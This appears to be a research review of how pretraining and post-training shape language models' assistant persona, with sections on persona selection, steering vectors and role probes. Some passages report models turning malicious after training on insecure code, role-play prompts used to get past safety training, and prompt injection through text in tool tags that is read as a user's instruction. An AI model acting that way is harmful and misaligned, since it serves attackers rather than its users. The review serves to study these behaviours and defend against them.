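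That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this, they no longer found a significant difference between newer and older models. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on such tasks.

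The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models an advantage over the rest similar to that of the newer models. Fine-tuning all the older models removed this advantage. Second, they changed the format of MMLU to compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead of showing the model four lettered options, and the newer models lost their advantage. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't seem to know more.

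The same training let older models beat guessing on MMLU with less pretraining. Without it, they began to do so at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of pretraining, about the amount used for Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at around $6 \times 10^{20}$, the level of Pythia-410M. The relationship between computation and accuracy also became much closer to a straight line.

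These experiments tested knowledge and arithmetic, with five worked examples in each prompt, so they aren't direct evidence about instruction-following, but the argument probably still applies. If developers add requests and answers to pretraining data, a newer base model may answer a bare request that an older one of the same size would have continued as a list. Someone comparing a small, older model with a large, newer one could then attribute this ability to size, even if the training data explains it.

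### Instruction data before post-training

Public information about text of this kind exists for several base models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected some of this information from the developers' technical reports.

| Base model | Relevant text before post-training |
|---|---|
| FLAN's base model | Dialogue data in pretraining |
| Pythia | Probably little, since its corpus is the Pile |
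| Qwen, OLMo 1.7, MAP Neo | Instruction data in pretraining |
| StableLM 2 | Some datasets rewritten to resemble tasks such as answering questions |
| OLMo 2 | Some instruction examples in mid-training |
| Olmo 3 | Part of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data in mid-training |

Hewitt and colleagues used an earlier version of OLMo-7B as a check on response tuning, so OLMo 1.7's instruction data don't affect that check.

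OLMo 2 may have learned from this kind of text even before mid-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the filter for DCLM-Baseline, OLMo 2's main source of web pages, uses a popular post-training dataset as a reference. The filter selects ordinary web pages, favouring those that resemble the answers in that dataset. A checkpoint from the middle of OLMo 2's pretraining is therefore a poor test of what a model would learn from unselected web text.

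Mid-training has made the boundary between base and tuned models harder to draw. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, still counts a model as a base model after mid-training, and describes mid-training data as unlabeled, usually domain-specific text. But according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data often include text in instruction format.

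*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models get some high-quality instruction data during mid-training, to prepare them for post-training. The share can be very small, as in *OctoThinker* (2025), where the mix is 1% instruction data, 10% questions with answers and 89% web text. Models trained with this 1% did better in later reinforcement learning than models without it, but only after 150 to 200 steps. Such a small share is easy to overlook in a description of a base model, but it could make a large difference to whether the model answers requests, since a thousand examples were enough for response tuning.

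### Models trained on text from before chatbots

A model trained only on old text can't have learned from chatbot transcripts how to answer requests. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on books and other texts from 1700 to 1913.

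Luo and colleagues asked both models whether they knew about a historical event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. The table shows results for events from before each model's cutoff date. An answer counts as informative if it contains correct information beyond what the question said about the event.

| Model | Informative, with the right year | Informative |
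|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |

The base models seldom gave a useful answer. After training on only 1,030 examples, TypewriterLM gave useful answers more than three times as often. Training on nearly 280 times as many examples further improved only the dates. A set of 1,030 examples can hardly have taught the model about hundreds of events. Much of this knowledge must have come from pretraining, and the tuning made the model more likely to use it in an answer.

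Only part of TypewriterLM's tuning data was old. Luo and colleagues built the responses from words in passages written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the matching requests for the set of about a thousand examples, and people checked them. Since models can learn to answer from responses alone, the age of the responses probably matters more than the age of the requests. If so, text from before 1914 contains enough for a model to learn the link between a question and its answer, though the base model needs some help to use it.

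Talkie's training relied more on modern models. Levine and colleagues first trained it on requests and responses taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar books. They then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and the average rating for instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during that stage. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, an earlier, smaller version was "speaking in listicles", a habit it could not have learned from etiquette manuals.

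*Chronologic* (2026), an independent benchmark of how well models represent the past, also shows the difference between ranking answers and writing them. When it scored models by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, talkie's base model came first in every category. In another comparison, which included commercial chat models, the base model scored 12.6 on generation tasks and the tuned version scored 32.9, but their scores on knowledge questions were close, at 20.3 and 22.6.

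Both models' training text contained some later material. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues list misdated documents and modern introductions to old books as possible sources of such material. These could describe later events, but they would seldom contain conversations with a chatbot.

None of these results shows how much modern web text matters, because that requires a comparison with an otherwise similar model. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using talkie's architecture and the same amount of training computation, and they offer it for controlled comparisons in their notes to *talkie 13b*. They compared the two models on language understanding, arithmetic and knowledge, but don't report how either base model responds to a bare request. Even that comparison would mix several causes,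 because web text includes forums and help pages and has far fewer scanning errors than text from old books.

Web text from before and after the arrival of ChatGPT would allow a closer comparison. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text in chronological order and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2021 checkpoint was trained on forums and help pages but few, if any, conversations with modern chatbots. However, the 2024 checkpoint was trained on more text overall, which could also explain any difference between the two. Training separate models on equal amounts of text from each period would avoid this problem.

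Kelly and colleagues' fine-tuned 2024 model averaged 31.3% on IFEval, ahead of two smaller models at 25.0% and 23.5%. About half of its fine-tuning examples came from sources designed for following precise instructions, and most of those came from a dataset made to resemble IFEval. Because the model was trained on the test task, its score is not a good guide to how readily web text alone would lead a model to follow instructions.

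### How far base models get without examples

Recent base models can solve many problems without worked examples in the prompt. Munjal and colleagues compared results with and without them on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations.

| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, with examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
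| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

These figures make the models look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use, because a model passed if any of twenty attempts was right, as on Math-500. Each of a base model's attempts started with a different likely first token and then continued greedily. This helps since base models often follow a question with more questions, and one of twenty openings may lead to a solution even if the others don't.

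Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models do better than tuned ones when neither gets examples. On GSM8K they report a gap of 33 points for Llama3-70B. That would mean the tuned version failed all twenty attempts at about 42% of the school maths problems, although it solved 91.5% when the prompt contained eight examples. An unsuitable prompt format or a mistake in extracting the final answers seems a more likely explanation than a real difference in ability. The researchers found a problem of this kind on Math-500, where the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grader but only 0.8 with another. Tuned and base models also used different sampling methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

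The table also suggests why researchers still give base models examples. Examples make little difference on GSM8K, where the larger models already do well, but add 9 to 16 points on the less familiar MedCalc. In 2021, Wei and colleagues suggested that models have trouble without examples when a prompt doesn't resemble their pretraining text. Examples also show the model what form a solution should take, which makes it easier for software to find the final answer.

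Including examples in the prompt makes sense when measuring knowledge or mathematical skill, because it removes a difficulty that isn't part of the test. But the examples also hide whether the model would have answered the request without them. To measure that, researchers would have to give a base model the request alone, take one ordinary sample and check whether it is an answer at all, even a wrong one.

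## Steering base models towards the assistant

A base model that doesn't answer a request may still be able to write a helpful assistant's lines, just as it can write those of other characters. If so, post-training might do little more than make the assistant the usual speaker. To test this, researchers have added steering vectors to base models and looked at who speaks in the resulting text.

### The persona selection model

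*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It argues that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and that post-training then selects one of these personas and refines it. The paper calls this persona "the Assistant" and reserves "AI assistant" for the whole system that people use.

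Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued in "Language Models as Agent Models" that a model predicting a text can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever produced it. The essay "Simulators", published the same year under the name janus, compared the model to a simulator that can run many characters. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play.

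A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as evidence about which character is speaking. For a request $x$, a reply $y$ in the training data and a character $c$, we can write this as Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a base model reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and assigns a 90% probability that the reply comes from a chatty forum member and 10% that it comes from a helpful expert. Suppose the forum member would write out a full recipe 1% of the time and the expert 50% of the time. One training example with a full recipe would raise the expert's probability to 85%, and a second would raise it above 99%. The training would change the probability of each character, but not what either knows about tiramisu. This would explain why so little training, such as response tuning on a thousand answers, can make a base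 model answer requests.

Marks and colleagues consider this strict version too strong for the evidence. In their own version, post-training can change the character as well as select it.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from narrow training that had surprisingly broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security vulnerabilities into code, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. The broader effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then not a sign of malice.

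A weakness of this explanation is that it came after the result. Careless programmers also write a lot of insecure code, so if the models had stayed harmless, the same theory could have explained that too. Steering a model with a direction that is supposed to represent the character tests the explanation more directly.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might only simulate characters, in which case any goals would belong to them. It might instead have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant. The researchers also describe a possibility between these, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping users engaged.

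They are also unsure whether the theory will remain accurate as developers do more post-training. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide to behaviour that year, but they did not measure this.

The theory is about which character speaks, and Marks and colleagues stress that the character is very different in kind from the network. On this view, a claim to be an AI in the assistant's turn suits the character.

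### Computing the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the difference between the default assistant and other characters in the activations of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. They collected 1,200 answers for each role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how you view people who take credit for others' work.

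Another model judged whether each answer fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the suitable answers to get a vector for the role. They obtained a vector for the default assistant from the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference

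$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar h_r$$

where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation for the default assistant and $\bar h_r$ is the average for the $r$th of $n$ fully played roles.

Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. On a scale with the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one end. The Assistant Axis was similar to this main direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

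This result depends partly on the choice of roles. The researchers drew up the list with help from Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes many mystics, monsters and other fantastical beings. A list of accountants and nurses could have had a different main direction, and subtracting its average from the default assistant would have given a different axis.

Steering along the axis can affect whether a tuned model writes as an AI. Lu and colleagues gave tuned models professional roles and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" Playing an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo, and when playing a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities instead, and strong steering made both Gemma and Llama write in a mystical,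 theatrical style.

### The base model's reading of the same answers

Lu and colleagues also ran the tuned Gemma model's role-play answers through its base version and repeated the analysis to see how much of this structure a base model already has. The three main directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model, and the vectors for each role had similarities of over 0.99.

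This shows that the base model's activations distinguish a bard's answer from a consultant's in much the same way as the tuned model's do. It doesn't show that the base model would produce either answer, or that it treats the assistant as a default. The tuned model wrote all the text, so the differences between characters were already in what the base model read. The 0.99 figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the vectors for two different roles are, because a model's activations often share a large component.

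The lists of the most extreme roles differ more between the base and tuned models than the cosine similarities suggest. The paper's table lists five roles for each model at each end of the main direction, and the two models share only "bohemian" and "bard" at one end and only "engineer" at the other. This doesn't contradict the main result, because with more than 400 role vectors, small changes can easily reorder the top five. The table's column headings are probably swapped, because the roles listed for the base model are the ones the main text gives for the tuned model.

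### Steering Gemma and Llama

For a test of what the axis does before post-training, Lu and colleagues computed it in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models didn't have to answer anyone. They continued five openings that invite a speaker to describe themselves:

- "My job is to"
- "My purpose is to"
- "I exist to"
- "I would describe myself as"
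- "People would say I am"

The researchers sampled 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength, or 2,000 per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each continuation in a few words and then sorted it into categories. The table shows what changed as they steered further towards the assistant.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| More common purposes | Supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants | The same |
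| Less common purposes | Spiritual or religious ones | The same |
| More common traits | Friendly, kind, helpful | The same |
| Less common traits | Energetic and outgoing, but also anxious, impatient and stubborn | Creative, curious, open-minded |

Lu and colleagues describe the fall in religious purposes as significant in both models. Some of this fall may come from how they built the axis. It points away from the average of all the played roles, which include a prophet and an oracle, so steering along it should make religious speakers less likely. A comparison with a random direction of the same length would show which changes come merely from disturbing the model.

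The speakers in these continuations were typically helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and that it acquired other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. This agrees with Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2 described itself as an AI much more often after supervised fine-tuning.

However, the test was poorly suited to detecting AI speakers. The ten categories of purpose include mental health, religion, medicine and family relationships, but not being an AI. A continuation such as "My purpose is to answer questions typed by users" would probably have gone under "other" or the category for creative and technical work. The researchers chose the categories after reading short summaries, so they would probably have noticed if AI speakers had been common, but they could have missed a small increase.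 The opening "My job is to" also makes a human speaker more likely, since people with jobs wrote most sentences that begin this way.

Lu and colleagues also steered along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis. In Gemma, this produced a larger rise in professional occupations and again fewer religious ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the results were unclear because the default assistant didn't lie at one end of that component. So the main difference between characters isn't always the contrast between the assistant and everyone else.

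### Directions from before post-training

The steering experiment shows that base models respond meaningfully to the Assistant Axis, but the axis comes from tuned models, so researchers might not have found it by studying base models alone. They can avoid this problem by taking a vector from a base model and adding it to a tuned one.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for character traits at many pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer both the finished base model and its post-trained versions. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the model after post-training. This is better evidence of continuity than the Assistant Axis, because the vectors can't contain anything the model learned in post-training. But a trait is only one part of a character, and a base model can have a direction for a trait without treating the assistant as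 its usual speaker.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion worked as well on base models as on tuned ones, although tuning had rearranged the representations. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that pretraining teaches a model to represent characters' emotions, but a probe can't show whether post-training selects a character.

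Giving a model a suitable character in pretraining may not be enough to change its behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose pretraining gave a chosen persona desired values from the start. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. One would expect this if the base model had learned about the character but not yet learned to speak as that character by default.

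### Trained vectors in Qwen3-4B-Base

Lu and colleagues steered base models towards helpful people, but an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base got a base model to write as an AI. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes steering vectors that come from training instead of from averaged activations. The experimenter froze the model's weights $\theta$ and trained a vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$ to lower the loss

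$$L(v) = -\sum_t \log p_{\theta, v}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) + \lambda \sum_l \lVert v_l \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, measured on dialogues while the vectors are active. The second keeps the vectors small. Once trained, a vector is the same for every token and every request, so it can't store a separate answer for each question.

The model has 36 layers. Using one vector per layer required training about 92,000 numbers. Using three per layer, added at different points in the layer's computation, required about 276,000, or roughly 0.007% of the model's four billion parameters. The dialogues came from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, and each run used between 100 and 20,000 of them. Training took at most about three hours on a home graphics card. Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish.

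Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the steered model on 25 tasks for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending the turn properly. One task asked for the capital of France, then about its history and population. The steered model came close to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on this small test, and using three vectors per layer scored about half a point higher than using one.

The steered model's main failure was that it sometimes didn't end its turn and went on to write the user's next message, although it produced the end marker much more often than the unsteered base model did. The problem was worse in long conversations and with repetitive requests, such as a series of sums. With vectors from a run on 1,250 dialogues, the model typically managed six to eight exchanges before this happened, provided the requests weren't too repetitive.

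That run worked best with the vectors at 1.5 times their trained strength. Other multipliers had stranger effects.

| Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|
| −1 | The model still continued the conversation but rarely ended its turn |
| About 3 | It tended to answer in Spanish |
| Above about 4 | It stopped immediately |

The model still continued the conversation when the vectors were reversed, which suggests that the dialogue format in the prompt was partly responsible. If the vectors represented only "being the assistant", reversing them should have produced something very unlike an assistant dialogue. The Spanish answers suggest that the vectors also contained things other than a character.

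More training data made the model worse at ending its turns. The experimenter suspects this happened because the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so the vectors also had to help predict what users write, which is less predictable. Training also cut each dialogue off at 256 tokens, so many long replies probably lost their endings. The two speakers' messages also differed in length between the smaller and larger sets of dialogues. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what the base model can represent.

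### What the trained vectors learned from dialogues

The post's title is overstated, because the vectors were themselves post-trained on the kind of dialogues that developers use for supervised fine-tuning, with much the same loss. The experiment shows that assistant behaviour doesn't require changing the model's weights, but not that it appears without training on assistant dialogues.

The vectors have only 92,000 trained values, so they can hardly contain French history or the rules of arithmetic, which must have come from the base model. But they could easily encode that the speaker is an AI, which takes one sentence in a prompt. The experimenter reports that the model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant, but this was not one of the four graded qualities, so there is no measured rate to compare with Šekrst's.

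The dialogues may have contributed little to this AI identity. At the rate Šekrst's counts imply for OLMo 2's instruction mixture, which is based on the Tülu 3 data, 1,250 dialogues would contain "as an AI language model" two or three times and "as an AI, I" about six times. The real numbers could be quite different, because the experimenter took dialogues from particular parts of the dataset and other phrases could also identify the assistant as an AI. But if such phrases were this rare, Qwen's base model had probably already learned to associate assistant turns strongly with AI speakers.

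That association doesn't have to come from a general understanding of what an assistant is. The developers of earlier Qwen models included instruction data in pretraining, and Qwen3's pretraining data may also contain conversations with chatbots. The vectors could then bring back a format and a character that the model had already seen many times. Steering would still select from what the model learned in pretraining, but the model would have learned part of that from the same kind of data that developers use in post-training.

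Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. One is to remove every dialogue in which the assistant mentions being an AI. The other is to train the same kind of vectors on a base model whose pretraining text contains no chatbots, such as TypewriterLM. If that model learned to answer questions but wrote as a Victorian schoolmaster, the answering would have come from the link between questions and answers in old text, and the assistant's AI identity would need another source.

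As with any steering vector, the result does not show whether "I" refers to the system producing the text. The vectors' training rewarded the model for predicting both the user's and the assistant's words, and nothing in that training made the model identify itself with either speaker.

### What selection leaves out

Some behaviors of post-trained models support the selection view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. The model didn't write as the assistant character in every context. Similarly, OLMo 2's Instruct model mostly stopped writing as an AI when Šekrst removed the chat template.

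The character can also change within a conversation, even after post-training. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that tuned models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the AI about its own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

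Lu and colleagues could hold the model closer to the assistant by changing an activation $h$ whenever it fell below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The formula raises $h$ to the threshold if it is below it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used role play to get around safety training, without lowering scores on general tests. The reduction suggests that post-training had not completely fixed the character in place.

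But some effects of post-training don't look like the choice of a speaker. In one of Marks and colleagues' experiments, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means answering a question about dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, it gave a much higher probability to the result that selected the assistant's preferred task. Its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

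Choosing the Assistant as the speaker for the assistant's turns would not produce this result, because the user is speaking at that point and the coin should be fair. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters' text, or that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events favour the Assistant. The network might also have acquired preferences of its own. All three explanations go beyond selecting a speaker, though the first still attributes the preferences to the Assistant. A model's ability to recognise its own text could be another sign that training has given one character a special status.

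Post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to descriptions of people. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on three tasks, using 57 personal attributes. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 attribute-task combinations, but differences between genders shrank in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction, which suggests the model was still using what it had learned in pretraining. But the theory that post-training only picks a character does not predict these uneven changes.

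It is unclear whether post-training can teach new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. If post-training can add skills like these, it could also add to what a model represents about the speaker.

The persona selection model allows for some of this, because it includes refinement as well as selection. However, "refinement" could cover almost any change to the assistant, including a change from a human consultant to an AI. To make the theory easier to test, researchers would have to specify in advance how much a character can change before it counts as a new one.

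Researchers can measure how post-training changes a model by comparing its internal features before and after. Marks and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Most features carry over from the base model, and in one study fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the continuity look greater than it is.

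Even a small share of new features could matter a great deal to how the model represents who is speaking. The new features researchers have found include some that respond to refusals and false information, and others that respond to questions about the model's emotions or to the tokens that mark the user's and assistant's turns.

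## Probes that measure which role a model assigns to a text

A chat model can tell who wrote a message from the role tag in front of it or from the way the message is written. The tag is reliable because software adds it, whereas anyone can imitate a style. A model that misjudges the source of a text may follow instructions from a web page as if its user had given them, which can be a security risk. The difference also matters for what post-training adds, because most models first learn what role tags mean at that stage, but a base model could already have learned how different speakers write.

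### Separating tags from style

Training a linear probe on chat transcripts to predict each token's role would not show whether the probe detects the role tag or the writing style, because in real conversations the text in user tags nearly always reads like a user's message.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) avoided this confound by using text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two pretraining collections, C4 and Dolma 3. They made five copies of each passage, each wrapped in the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool output. The reasoning role holds the working that some models write before their final answer. This gave 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens. A phrase such as "Beginners BBQ Class!", an example from their summary of the work, appears once in each role.

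Because all five copies contain the same words, the probe can only use the effect of the tags on the activations of those words. The researchers left out the activations of the tags themselves. At each layer $\ell$, the probe turns the activation $h$ of a token into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P_\ell(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

Here $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the values the probe learns for role $r$. A token's reasoning score, for example, is the probability the probe gives to the reasoning role. The main results come from a middle layer. Mogford, who replicated part of the work in a LessWrong post, reports that this is layer 12 for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

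In many reasoning models, the final answer comes after a block of reasoning, so a probe could recognise the assistant role just from the text's distance to that block. Ye and colleagues prevented this by putting random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

They accepted a probe only if it worked on both new web text and ordinary conversations with correct tags. The second requirement is sensible, but it could have favoured probes that respond to style, because the style of each message in those conversations matches its tag.

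### The gardening conversation

Ye and colleagues used a short chat with gpt-oss-20b as a detailed example. A beginner asks how to grow tomatoes, then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each answer, the model writes reasoning that begins "The user wants" and continues in terse notes such as "Keep short."

The researchers ran the same conversation through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. For each kind of text, the table shows the average score for its original role.

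| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

When the tags are correct, the probes could be detecting either the tags or the style. Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, so the text alone was enough to produce them. Reasoning placed inside user tags had a user score of only 2%, which should have been high if the tags determined the result.

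The probes can respond to very specific features of style. In gpt-oss-20b's chat format, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Ye and colleagues found that the token without a space strongly raised the reasoning score by itself, while the one with a space did not. Some of what they call style is therefore a trace of the chat format that remains after the tags are removed.

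The system score also falls steadily the further a token is from the start of the text, and inserting system tags later in the text did not change the score. System messages normally come first, so a model can usually recognise them from their position, without using their tags.

### User messages in four models

One conversation with gpt-oss-20b could be a special case, particularly since Ye and colleagues say that this model separates all the roles unusually well. Every model they tested clearly separated user from assistant text, but a linear probe could distinguish reasoning text in fewer of them.

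Their larger test therefore used user messages from 200 real conversations. Each model wrote its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in that model's style. They then compared each conversation with correct tags to a version that was entirely inside tool tags.

| Model | User score, correct tags | Tool score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
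| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User scores inside the tool tags stayed above 75% in all four models, whereas they would have been close to zero if the tags determined the scores. Scores for the models' own replies changed even less, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The pattern was similar at other layers.

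The tags had some effect, since the tool score rose in every model. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's odds in favor of the user role fell from about 330:1 to about 7:1. Percentages close to 100 can make such a large change look small. These odds are only a rough guide because they come from scores averaged over many tokens.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models use one internal feature to represent both whether a text is tagged as reasoning and whether it sounds like reasoning, and that style affects this feature more than the tag does when the two conflict.

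### What a shared direction shows

Training never required the probes to distinguish one style from another, yet in four models they matched user text with the user role and assistant text with the assistant role. This is unlikely to be an accident, so tags and style must have something in common in the activations.

The effects of tags and style on a model's activations may not have much in common. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a probe trained only on tags read just the first, classifying text as reasoning if that number was positive and as user text if it was negative. Reasoning tags add (2, 0) to the activation, user tags add (−2, 0), and reasoning style adds (3, 13).

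| Reasoning text in | Activation | Probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tags | (5, 13) | 5 |
| No tags | (3, 13) | 3 |
| User tags | (1, 13) | 1 |

The probe would classify the text as reasoning in all three cases, as in the gardening conversation. The second number, which the probe ignores, accounts for about 95% of the squared length of the style's effect. Another part of the network could use that number to tell style from tags. Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they say the two are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

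Mogford's replication suggests that style overlaps little with the directions that the probes read. On gpt-oss-20b, about 95% of the difference between text in the model's reasoning style and a plainer rewording lay outside those directions. The replication found effects with the same sign as the original's, but one of the main measures of style was about 67% at layer 12, compared with 87% at layer 8.

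Mogford also tested whether the model uses what the probe measures. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score but had little effect on whether the model complied with a request. A direction designed specifically to change compliance also failed, so the first result does not show that the probe's direction is unimportant. Replacing whole stretches of activations did change the model's behaviour, but so did random changes of the same size, and Mogford leaves the question open. In a reply to the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe directions are measurements taken downstream of the role feature, not the cause.

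*How Language Models Choose Sides (2026)* found a similar gap between predicting Llama-3.1-8B's behavior and controlling it. The model received conflicting instructions from the system and the user, and the paper identified directions that predict which side it will follow. Steering with an average of directions from individual conflicts raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen mainly for separating the two outcomes well didn't give comparable control.

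### Conversations without tags and inside other messages

As Šekrst warned about OLMo 2's Instruct model, text without tags is unusual input for a tuned model. Without tags, the words are the best remaining evidence of who is speaking, so the model isn't wrong to use them.

The untagged gardening conversation still had some chat context, because Ye and colleagues kept gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, which begins "You are ChatGPT", in every version. This prompt could have led the model to predict a chat, and we don't know whether the scores would be as high without it.

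The version inside user tags is a stronger test because the tags and the style indicate different roles. But users can send words they didn't write, for example by quoting someone or pasting in an old transcript. A good representation of the gardening text would record that the user sent all of it and that some of it is a model's reasoning.

The probe can't measure sender and style separately, because its scores for the roles have to add up to one. A reasoning score of 85% leaves at most 15% for the user role, even if the activations also contain clear information about who sent the message. Researchers could test whether the activations contain both kinds of information by training one probe for the sender and another for the style. The training text would have to include every style in every role, so that neither probe could infer the sender from the style or the reverse.

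### When tags matter more

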